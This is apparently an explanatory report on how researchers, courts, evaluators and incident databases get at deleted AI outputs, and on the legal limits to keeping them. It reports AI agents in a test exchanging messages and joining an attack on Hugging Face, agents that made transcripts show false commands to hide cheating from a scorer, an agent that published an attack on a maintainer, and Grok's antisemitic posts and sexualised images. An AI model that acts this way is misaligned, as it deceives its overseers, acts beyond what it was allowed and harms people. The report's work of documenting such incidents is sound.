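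Outsiders have no general right to material that the parties exchange before trial. They can read complaints, and usually the exhibits that a party files openly or shows to a jury. They can also ask the judge to unseal documents, as newspapers often do. If the parties settle, most of the logs stay private. The chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her 14-year-old son, so most of the records in that case probably stayed private.

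### Agreements with outside evaluators

A company can also choose to let outsiders in. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually clear account of what its investigators saw:

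| Records the investigators saw | Matters outside the investigation or the data |
|---|---|
| More than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board | A small fraction of the agents' communication, which the data didn't capture |
| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and raw reasoning, nearly all from 7 July or later | Earlier incidents during training |
| Answers from OpenAI staff | The later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure |
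| | OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes |

The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. They went back once to find out how OpenAI had put the data together, and again after they pointed out gaps and OpenAI offered a fuller set of transcripts. If they had accepted the first selection, they would have based their conclusions on a less complete record, and readers might not have known. Anyone who receives logs from a company should ask how it chose them and what it left out.

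The investigation also showed that a company's log can be wrong even if nobody at the company has altered it. Some agents learned to hide signs of cheating from the automatic scorer by making a transcript show one command while they ran another. METR found such false entries, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A hash taken afterwards would not reveal them, so an investigator needs a second source, such as the records of the server the agent used.

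The volume of data also forced METR to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions. METR's private report had more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in public, so METR paraphrased others. To its credit, METR also admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its findings, but a court-appointed investigator would not have had the same worry.

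On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Boero reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but according to EconoTimes, it can require them to remove certain sensitive material (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

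Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but it reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they must take METR's word for much of the evidence behind its conclusions.

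These terms leave room for disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a finding the company is unlikely to have chosen to publicize.

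On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements to embed assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that it expects to deepen access over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

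Apollo's terms are among the most detailed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which is useful because readers can at least see that a question went unanswered.

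| | METR at OpenAI, August 2026 | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three people for six days | Six people, working in the company's offices | Six people for four months |
| Records | Messages and transcripts from one incident | Internal tools and extensive non-public data | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
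| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Any non-public information, in the study published in November | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluators may say about redactions | Whether OpenAI removed anything important | Whether Anthropic removed anything and whether findings depended on it | How the redactions affect the conclusions |

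Companies have accepted less control than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* notes that in an earlier pilot, they had no right to approve METR's industry-wide report.

None of OpenAI's four new agreements with outside organisations seems to cover the answers that ChatGPT gives the public. Apollo is studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of reviewing the company's internal tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. An evaluator who heard about a harmful answer that OpenAI had removed would have no clear right to see the log, even if they were working at the company's offices.

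### Researchers with no lawsuit and no contract

A researcher who isn't suing anyone and has no agreement with the company can rarely obtain the log of a particular deleted output. Only Article 40 could give them access, and it applies only when the service is very large, the research concerns risks in the EU, and the company still has the data.

The DSA also requires platforms to file a short statement in a public database when they remove a user's content. The statement gives the date, the reason and whether software detected the problem, but not the removed text. A count of these statements could show a sudden increase in removals. The count may miss removed outputs of a platform's own bot, because the requirement covers content that users provide.

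Most of the surviving evidence is second-hand: court filings, evaluators' reports, regulators' decisions and leaks. Each can show that a failure happened, and sometimes why, but someone else has usually chosen which parts the public sees.

The researcher can still make it more likely that a fuller record will exist later. The most effective step is to find an affected user within days, since that person can demand their own data and, if they may sue, have a lawyer ask the company to preserve the rest. The researcher can also write to the regulator straight away, giving the addresses, times and conversation IDs and asking for a retention order that names the outputs, the instructions behind them and the deletion records. An Article 40 application can follow. If the company has received a retention order by then, the data is much more likely to still exist when the regulator's request arrives.

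## How do incident databases handle failures whose original output is gone?

Researchers who can't see a company's logs often start with an incident database, a public catalogue of AI failures. One of the best known is the AI Incident Database, which human editors maintain. In September 2026, its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page showed incident number 1,697 and report number 7,977. Databases like this mostly collect accounts of failures, and rarely the outputs themselves.

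### Reports and incidents

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of record. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing, with a title, author, date, address and text. An incident is the editors' summary of one event, usually about 500 characters long, with the reports attached. If a second newspaper covers the event, or a victim sues, the editors add a report to the same incident.

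The database records public allegations of harm or near harm. Its editors don't rule on whether every allegation is true, so an entry proves that someone made the allegation publicly. Many bad outputs never get an entry because the editors look for a specific event in which an AI system contributed to harm or nearly did. A wrong answer that nobody relied on normally counts as a product error, and an answer doesn't qualify merely because it is offensive.

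To open a new incident, the editors choose a main source in this order of preference:

1. a public primary document that directly establishes the event, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing or a company's disclosure;
2. an independent report with clear sourcing and a stable public address;
3. a specialised or local source with facts that nobody else has;
4. a first-hand social media post, if it is the only direct evidence and the editors can preserve or corroborate it.

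Incident databases sensibly try to avoid screenshots and reposts whose origin nobody can trace, but their ranking of sources is awkward for deleted outputs. The user who captured the output is closest to the event but ranks fourth, while a newspaper that describes the same screenshot ranks second. The newspaper's article is better evidence if a reporter saw the live post or questioned the user, but not if the reporter only copied a viral image. The New York Times' mistaken report of the Golden Gate Bridge answer, for example, could have ranked second.

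Once the editors accept a source, they copy its text into the database. They may remove menus, adverts and cookie notices, but they must not silently paraphrase, summarise or improve it. If a badly formed source needs heavy conversion, they should keep the original file where possible so that another editor can check the conversion.

If people dispute whether something is authentic or AI-generated, the entry's title has to attribute the finding, as in "Video Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated". A detection tool's verdict may not be enough to state the finding as fact. When later reporting undermines an entry's main premise, the editors revise the entry and may remove it from the incident collection.

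The project also publishes dated snapshots of the whole database. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to note which snapshot they used, because edits and merged records change the live totals. Someone who downloaded a snapshot in August 2025 could also check the database itself by comparing the snapshot's text of a news article with the text on the site today. Copies stored elsewhere would also remain available if the project could no longer pay for hosting. The AI Incident Database's *Funding the AIID* describes rising hosting costs and appeals for sponsors.

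### One deleted post in the database

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted that Hitler would "spot the pattern and handle it decisively". The post entered the database through a Reuters article, *X removes posts by Musk chatbot Grok after antisemitism complaints* (2025), which the editors attached to incident 1146. The table shows how the main fields record the post.

| Field | What the database holds | What is missing |
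|---|---|---|
| Address | A link to the Reuters article | The post's own address and ID number |
| Author | Reuters and three journalists | The user who asked the question, and whoever saved the post |
| Date | 8 July 2025 | The time of the post |
| Text | The article, with seven words from the post | The rest of the post, the question and the thread |
| Implicated systems | Grok and X | The model version and the system prompt |

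The article quotes the company's notice about removing the posts at greater length than the posts themselves. It is dated 8 July but mentions that X's chief executive resigned on Wednesday, 9 July, so it is a later version. The editors' guide classes the removal of content as a "response" to an incident, so the database can record that a company deleted something, but the guide has no field for a saved copy of the deleted output or its hash.

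The AI Incident Database's full entry for the episode, *Grok Chatbot Reportedly Posts Antisemitic Statements Praising Hitler on X*, has 34 reports, all from news organisations, including opinion columns and a round-up of late-night comedy. Many describe the same few posts and some reuse agency copy, so the entry contains fewer than 34 independent accounts.

One New York Times piece appears twice, the second time with the label "AI Translated". The troll account that prompted Grok's response calls the flood victims "white kids" in the first version and "white children" in the second. Software probably translated a foreign-language edition back into English. A researcher who found only the second version would quote words the account never posted.

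The entry's title still includes "reportedly", although xAI apologised for the posts and the current guide lets editors state an admitted event directly. The entry also lists both xAI and Grok as deployers, a mistake under the current guide because Grok is a product. Neither matters much here, but if attribution were disputed, a careless reader could mistake such a label for a finding.

A news article can preserve more than the Reuters story does. IBTimes UK's *'Mechahitler Grok' Goes on Pro-Nazi Tirade* carries several sentences of a Grok post about its "MechaHitler mode", followed by the account name and the date. The layout looks like that of a post embedded with X's own code. That code normally includes the post's text and a link containing its ID number, and both can stay in the article after X deletes the post. Since the ID encodes the posting time, researchers should check the source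 code of early articles as well as their visible text. The IBTimes UK article isn't among the 34 in the database.

### Facts that nobody can recover

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews the problems editors had with more than 750 incidents. Some facts, such as the model's version, are known to someone but unavailable to outsiders. Others are unattainable because the system never logged them or someone destroyed the logs. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps. Causes can also be unattainable, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system.

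The database's basic editing method doesn't explicitly deal with the uncertainty that remains when the original output is gone, but one of the classification schemes built on it does. Its annotators mark each technical fact as "known" or "potential", quote the passage that supports it and explain their reasoning. For the Grok episode, an annotator could mark the antisemitic posts as known and xAI's explanation of their cause as potential. If xAI later released logs that confirmed its explanation, another annotator could change the second label to "known". But annotators had applied the scheme to only 188 incidents by 2024, about a quarter of the total.

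Paeth and colleagues also discuss repeated failures, such as a popular chatbot giving thousands of people the same bad answer. Editors can't sensibly open a separate incident for each case, so they can record a similar event as a "variant" of a known incident if the system, causes and harms match. To do this, they need to know which system was involved and roughly why it failed, which is hard to establish from a cropped screenshot.

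### The OECD's monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database that relies much more on software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-tracking service first groups articles about the same event. OpenAI models then classify the event as an incident if AI led to harm, a hazard if it plausibly could have, or neither. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three of the articles.

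The OECD doesn't verify the articles. It is developing a way for people to submit incidents, but for now a deleted output can enter the database only if a news outlet covers it. The model writes the summary when an event first enters the database. The database adds new articles to the event for four days, and later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. This suits breaking news, but a company's explanation or a newspaper's correction often comes later.

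The OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025) dates the episode to 6 July, when xAI changed the public prompt. The AI Incident Database dates it to 8 July, the day of the worst posts. Both dates are defensible, but a researcher who matched the two databases by date would count the episode twice. If the four days began on 6 July, they ended before xAI published its explanation late on 11 July.

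The monitor is better suited to studying news coverage. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses it to sort coverage into 14 themes and track which ones gain or lose attention.

### Finding failures on social media

Databases that depend on journalists miss failures that don't make good stories. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, therefore looked for incidents directly on X. They wanted cases of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers don't share. They also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and had four stages:

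1. They collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI along with a word suggesting misbehaviour or shock, and that contained an image or a share link.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep doubtful ones. This left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Of these, 895 scored at least 5 and described real use, not an experiment.
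4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents. One agent's mass deletion of a user's emails had produced 112 posts.

The passing scores are much less uniform than the word "incident" suggests:

| Score | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, with scheming-related behaviour likelier than a mundane cause, but partial, minor or of somewhat doubtful credibility | 516 |
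| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of limited misbehaviour | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe or more clearly strategic | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious scheming | 0 |

About 74% of the incidents only just passed. With a threshold of 6, there would have been 182.

The merging also left some doubtful counts. The software had combined five posts about the coding service Replit, and the final review split them into five incidents. By the paper's descriptions, one is a later report of a database deletion already on the list, another is a follow-up to a codebase wipe also on the list, and a third is a round-up of failures by several products. The effect on the total is small, but the example shows how hard it is to count events from posts about them. The paper calls this stage a manual review, yet its software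 list names Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool used for it.

### The test of the scoring

To choose a model for the scoring, Shaffer Shane and colleagues had two experts rate 52 posts and had each of nine models rate the same posts three times. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts agreed with each other at 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against their consensus, the highest of the nine models.

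This doesn't show that the model was a better judge than either expert. The consensus was usually the average of two people's scores, which is less erratic than one person's and so easier to agree with. The measure is also forgiving about the decision that matters most. It gives a disagreement between scores $i$ and $j$ the weight

$$w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{9^2}$$

If the model scores a post 4 and the experts score it 5, the disagreement has a weight of 1/81, while a 0 where the experts gave a 9 has a weight of 1. But the difference between 4 and 5 determines whether a post becomes an incident. A better test would use a few hundred posts with scores near that threshold and report how often the model put them on the wrong side.

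### Judging authenticity from the post

Shaffer Shane and colleagues identify four ways a post could mislead them, and they defend against each mainly by instructing the scoring model. The last column is an assessment of what could still get through.

| Threat | Instruction to the model | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| A doctored screenshot | Filter out promotions, scams, memes and jokes, and assess whether the evidence is plausible | A sober, plausible forgery |
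| A false or exaggerated claim about what happened | Lower the score if the context is unclear or the user's prompting might explain the behaviour | A staged chat whose instructions the user left out |
| An ordinary error that looks like scheming | If in doubt, assume an error | An error that the AI later "admits" was deliberate |
| An experiment instead of real use | Detect experiments, which the researchers then exclude | An experiment that the post doesn't mention |

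The third row affects many of the paper's examples, in which an AI confessed to lying after the user confronted it. The confession is also a model output, and the model may have produced it because the user's question implied guilt.

The method's main weakness is that a language model judges plausibility mostly from the post itself. Its prompt has it imagine a sceptical researcher "seeing only this post". Such a reader can spot a joke or an advertisement, but a competent forger would make the transcript look ordinary and describe it calmly. The test on 52 posts can't show how often such forgeries pass, because the experts also scored the posts from their text and images. If both the experts and the model rated a forgery as plausible, the test would count that as agreement. To measure the error, someone would have to mix known forgeries with transcripts checked against users' accounts and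 see whether the model could separate them.

The instructions can also exclude genuine failures. The model has to penalise posts by users who seem paranoid or who talk to the AI at length about its consciousness. That removes many unreliable reports, but people a chatbot has drawn into delusions may write the same way.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some of their incidents may be inauthentic. They researched the background of some and suggest that others using the data could contact the person who posted. They also want future versions to favour share links, which preserve the chatbot's words but don't rule out a staged conversation. One striking example is a screenshot that appears to show Claude trying to hide its reasoning from a second model that summarises it for users. They say they couldn't verify it and treat it as an idea to test in experiments.

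A few incidents have evidence beyond the post. The one that scored 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released its system prompt, which contained no explicit instruction to do this. The attack was public, but readers have to trust the owner about the prompt.

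Outside evidence can also change how an incident is interpreted. The study describes how Claude Code deleted a company's entire online infrastructure, including two and a half years of students' work. The AI Incident Database holds a developer's own timeline of what appears to be the same event. The developer had forgotten to give the deployment tool its record of what already existed, which was on an old computer. Amazon's support staff found a surviving backup, and the database was back about a day later. The timeline makes a mistake seem more likely than scheming, and Amazon's records could confirm parts of the timeline.

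### Is a noisy signal still useful?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues reply that not every report has to be reliable. They compare their data with the Yellow Card scheme, which British patients use to report suspected reactions to medicines. The regulator can't be sure of each report, but a sudden cluster may still reveal a dangerous drug.

The reply works fairly well for trends. The study found 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. Suppose that every incident in the first month was genuine. For genuine incidents to have risen only 1.7-fold, the last month could have had about 110 of them, so the share of false ones would have to be

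$$1 - \frac{1.7 \times 65}{319} \approx 65\%$$

That seems high, though the last month came just after the Moltbook craze had shown how much attention a strange AI transcript could get. Even if every incident was genuine, the rise wouldn't prove that AI systems had become more inclined to scheme. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that more people were using agents, the agents were more capable, and users may have become more willing to report incidents.

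The comparison with medicines is weaker for individual cases, because a user on X may gain followers by inventing a failure, while a patient gains little by inventing a side effect. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a broader objection to research on scheming, comparing it with earlier work on apes' language, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes and too readily saw human traits in animals. Collecting 698 anecdotes from real use answers the complaint that laboratory tests are artificial, but not the complaint about relying on anecdotes.

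The project continues as the Loss of Control Observatory. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, mostly from software developers. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 in July, almost double the number in June. If July's total was only slightly above 300, June had far fewer incidents than the 319 that the original study found in the month to 12 March. Either the numbers fell in the spring or the method changed, so extrapolating the original study's growth rate would be unwise.

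Databases can also differ widely in what they count as one incident. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* records the whole study as a single incident, using 15 articles about it. The OECD's software labelled 14 of the articles as incidents and the other as a hazard because it detected no reports of direct harm in that one. The articles add no evidence about the 698 cases because they all describe the same study.

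### An entry that others could check

A database could make its entries much easier to verify by storing the following for each one:

- **The output.** This should be a browser recording or the original file, with its hash and a trusted timestamp. For most of the X posts they cite as examples, Shaffer Shane and colleagues give only a summary and a link.
- **Its address and ID number.** The database should keep these separately from the address of any article about the output.
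- **Who saved it, when and how.** Editors should also note whether they received the file from that person or found a repost.
- **The context.** Editors should write "missing" where they looked for part of it, such as the system prompt, and couldn't find it, because a blank field could also mean that nobody looked.
- **Separate captures.** The number of people who saved the output independently is more informative than the number of articles.
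- **The company's answer.** The entry should give the company's exact words and say which records it checked before it admitted or denied the output.
- **The status of each claim.** The "known" and "potential" labels that Paeth and colleagues describe would work well here, with the supporting passage beside each label.
- **Changes to the entry.** A public edit history and dated snapshots would let readers see what the editors had changed.

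The AI Incident Database already has an edit history and snapshots. Its editors could still add a good deal to incident 1146, including the published prompt history, xAI's full statement and any post IDs that survive in the code of news articles. They could also ask the people who took screenshots in July 2025 for the original files, though a timestamp added now could not show that the files predate the deletions.

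## When is it unlawful or wrong to keep a deleted output?

Saving everything at once is good advice for most outputs, but some are illegal to hold and others hurt a real person each time someone copies them. The limits depend mainly on the content:

| Content of the output | Can an ordinary researcher keep a copy? | What can the researcher publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | No | Counts and non-identifying descriptions |
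| Sexualised images of real adults | Sometimes, with a strong reason and preferably the person's consent | Descriptions |
| Nazi or terrorist propaganda | Often, but the rules vary by country | Blurred images or descriptions |
| Posts that name or quote a private person | Usually, with safeguards | A copy without the identifying details |
| The bot's own words about nobody in particular | Usually, subject to the platform's terms | The full text |

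### Sexual images of children

British law bans creating, possessing or distributing images of child sexual abuse, including AI-generated ones, according to the UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Germany also punishes possession (*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, 2026). In the American case *United States v. Anderegg*, a court dismissed a charge of privately possessing obscene AI images of fictional minors but let the production and distribution charges proceed (Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*). A researcher couldn't safely rely on that ruling to keep Grok's images, because many were edits of real photos and federal law separately bans sexually explicit images altered to show an identifiable child.

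Saving an image just long enough to hash it doesn't solve the legal problem, because English courts treat deliberate downloading as "making" an image, and the "legitimate reason" defence covers possession but not making.

A few bodies are allowed to handle such files. British police keep millions of them in the Child Abuse Image Database. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025) describes the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, as one of the few organisations licensed to search for them. Its analysts judge whether each item meets the criminal threshold, then seek its removal or make a hash so that others can recognise copies (IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*). In the United States, companies report such images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and must preserve the contents of each report for a year.

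A researcher who finds such an image should stop recording, take no screenshot and submit nothing to a web archive. They can note the time, the account and the addresses of both the post and the image file, send these to the IWF or the equivalent body in their country, and keep the reference number. The file's address matters because an image can stay online after the platform removes the post.

Running the prompt again isn't an option either, because a successful test would create another illegal image. AI companies have the same problem. The British minister Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, wrote that existing law blocked them from testing their models or exposed them to significant legal risk. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, lets ministers authorise testers through regulations. Hanson's amendments extended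 the planned defence to tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The defence covers testing, so it wouldn't protect a researcher who kept an image that a bot had already posted.

In the United States, the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a narrow safe harbour for companies that test their models for this risk. Tech Policy Press adds that the Justice Department could publish a "comfort letter", similar to its 2022 promise not to charge good-faith security researchers with hacking. Arkansas already exempts such testing from its own law, but the exemption doesn't protect against federal prosecution. Neither federal proposal would cover archiving.

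### How researchers counted Grok's images

In the first days of 2026, three groups measured the surge in altered photos that led to the EU's retention order. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from an analytics company for their New York Times article, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample, and The Decoder reported the results in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Bouchaud (2026) collected images for *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics.

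| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 or 9 January (accounts differ) | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Classification | Two AI models, with a selection checked by hand | An AI tool | Google's Gemini, with 100 images checked by hand |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in a sexual pose, underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids | Anyone in "minimal attire" |
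| Result | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million | 53% of the sample |
| Children | No separate figure | 101 in the sample, about 23,000 in total | 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire |

The gap between 41% and 65% is mostly unsurprising, since CCDH also counted men and children and used a broad definition. Its estimate for children is less precise than the published total of 23,338 suggests. Allowing only for the luck of the draw, the 95% range for the number in such a sample is about

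$$101 \pm 1.96\sqrt{101} \approx 81 \text{ to } 121$$

Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X, so the total could be from 19,000 to 28,000, before accounting for classifier errors. Bouchaud's 30 images are a smaller share, 0.15% compared with 0.5%. The period he studied ended just as the surge began, and he searched by hand only the 2% of images in which Gemini had judged someone to be 18 or younger.

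CCDH's count of 23,000 included swimwear, and criminal law generally sets a higher threshold, so the figure is not a count of illegal images, although Vergnolle's article describes an estimate of that size as images of child sexual abuse. On 8 January the IWF announced that it had found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum, whose users boasted of making them with Grok (Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026)). Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the IWF had found nothing from Grok on X that was so clearly illegal, but such images could still have been there. Bouchaud describes Grok complying with a request for an explicit sexual image based on a post that seems to have come from a teenager.

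His report gives the wording of some requests but withholds the resulting images "to minimize harms". CCDH must at least have kept the addresses of the images of children it found, because 29% were still accessible when it checked on 15 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that images from removed posts could still be opened at their direct addresses, but doesn't mention whether CCDH stored the files.

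Anyone who downloads an unfiltered sample during an episode like this risks collecting illegal material. Sending the sample to a commercial AI model for classification makes another copy. It's safer to collect only the text, times and addresses at first, and to get legal advice and an authorised body's help before fetching any images.

### Adults and the right to erasure

On 5 January a woman replied "Immediately delete this" to a sexualised image of herself on X. A researcher who saves the image acts against her wishes, even if the aim is to hold xAI to account. Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent is a crime in England, so even sending the file to a colleague needs a good legal reason. Since May 2026, American platforms have had to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, which makes it more urgent to ask victims whether they want evidence kept.

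The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased. It can apply to a researcher's copy of a post as well as to the platform's. Article 17 has several exceptions, of which three matter most here:

- **Freedom of expression and information.** This can cover journalism and some academic work.
- **Archiving in the public interest, research and statistics.** The exception applies only if erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it, and the holder must have safeguards, such as removing names that the work doesn't need.
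- **Legal claims.** A copy can stay if someone needs it to bring or defend a claim.

What the research exception allows someone to keep depends on their research question. A researcher who wants to know how often Grok repeated an antisemitic phrase can delete the names of the people it insulted. Someone studying whether Grok identified strangers correctly may need the names, at least until they have checked each case.

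A victim can also ask the company to keep the data but stop using it, instead of erasing it. Article 18 allows this if the company's use of the data was unlawful, or if the company no longer needs the data but the victim needs it for a legal claim. For a woman who wants an image off X but may sue, this is much better than deletion. She should also ask the company to keep the request that produced the image and the name of the account that made the request.

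### Whose deletion should researchers honour?

Migliarini and colleagues released @GrokSet as post IDs without the text, to ensure that "deleted content is not preserved for future research". The format also makes whoever retrieves the text responsible for complying with the GDPR and X's terms. They have a good case for users' posts, because someone who tagged Grok in a post and deleted it the next day didn't agree to take part in a permanent study.

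The opposing view is that a company's bot has no privacy of its own. The right to be forgotten belongs to living people, and xAI removing Grok's praise of Hitler differs from a teenager removing an embarrassing photo. Migliarini and colleagues also argue that building defences requires exposing Grok's toxic outputs, which is difficult if the worst ones disappear from the data.

Both arguments run into trouble when the bot writes about a person. Consider three of its posts:

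1. Grok praises Hitler and mentions nobody else. Nobody's privacy is at stake, so there is little reason to honour the deletion.
2. Grok names a woman who has nothing to do with a video and accuses her of celebrating children's deaths. The company has no privacy interest, but she does. She may want every copy gone, or she may want one as evidence. If a researcher can reach her safely, her answer should count for more than xAI's.
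3. Grok quotes a user's message, and the user then deletes it. The reply may make no sense without the quotation. A paraphrase protects the user better than removing the name, since a search engine may still find the exact words.

The ID-only format treats all three alike, because a missing ID doesn't show who deleted the post or why. It doesn't fully protect people either. The dataset's creators replaced users' names and handles with codes, but their paper reproduces a thread in which Grok discusses two named people whose accounts X had restricted in Turkey. The paper will still preserve that thread if X or a user deletes it.

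A fairer rule would be to keep the bot's words by default, remove private people's details from public copies, and drop users' own posts when they delete them, unless there is a strong public interest in keeping them. Posts by politicians or chief executives would often meet that test. A person would have to judge each post, which is hard with a million of them, and X's terms may forbid publishing the text anyway.

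### Scraping, copyright and takedowns

X prohibits scraping, the automated collection of posts, without its permission. In 2023 it sued CCDH, which had scraped posts for research criticising the platform, and said the group had cost it "tens of millions of dollars in lost revenues". In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit and refused to let X amend it. He said the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Fortune, 2024).

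X appealed, arguing that it sued over unlawful access to its data, not over the report, and that CCDH was engaged in activism, not newsgathering (MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*). The appeal judges seemed sceptical at a hearing. One questioned X's claim for damages, and another doubted that nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information (Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*). There seems to have been no ruling by early December 2026.

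Even if CCDH wins, researchers won't have a general right to scrape. Breyer objected to X using a contract claim to recover losses caused by criticism. A platform that could show damage to its servers would have a different case. The digital-rights group EFF had argued more broadly that courts should refuse to enforce the ban on scraping against such research. It also notes that the cost of suits like this can be enough to deter critics, and CCDH has been defending this one for more than three years.

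X lost a separate scraping case in May 2024, partly because of copyright law (Techdirt's *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024)). Users generally own the copyright in their posts, so X can't act as though it does. xAI would also struggle to claim copyright in most of Grok's replies, since American law doesn't protect text that has no human author. But a photo that a user asked Grok to alter normally has a copyright owner, who can demand that an archive remove it.

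Companies can obstruct research without suing anyone. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked work by the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch on sexualised images. Website owners can also sometimes hide archived copies of their sites. The Internet Archive refused a request from Joy-Ann Reid's lawyers to remove copies of her old blog, but the Wayback Machine automatically hid them when someone later added an exclusion to the blog's robots.txt file.

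Some have also called for legal protection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that good-faith AI research still lacks a clear safe harbour under American copyright and anti-hacking law. A useful safe harbour for preserving outputs would cover collecting and securely storing public posts, and would protect researchers from claims under a platform's terms. It should also require them to remove personal details before publication.

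### Sealed files and redacted copies

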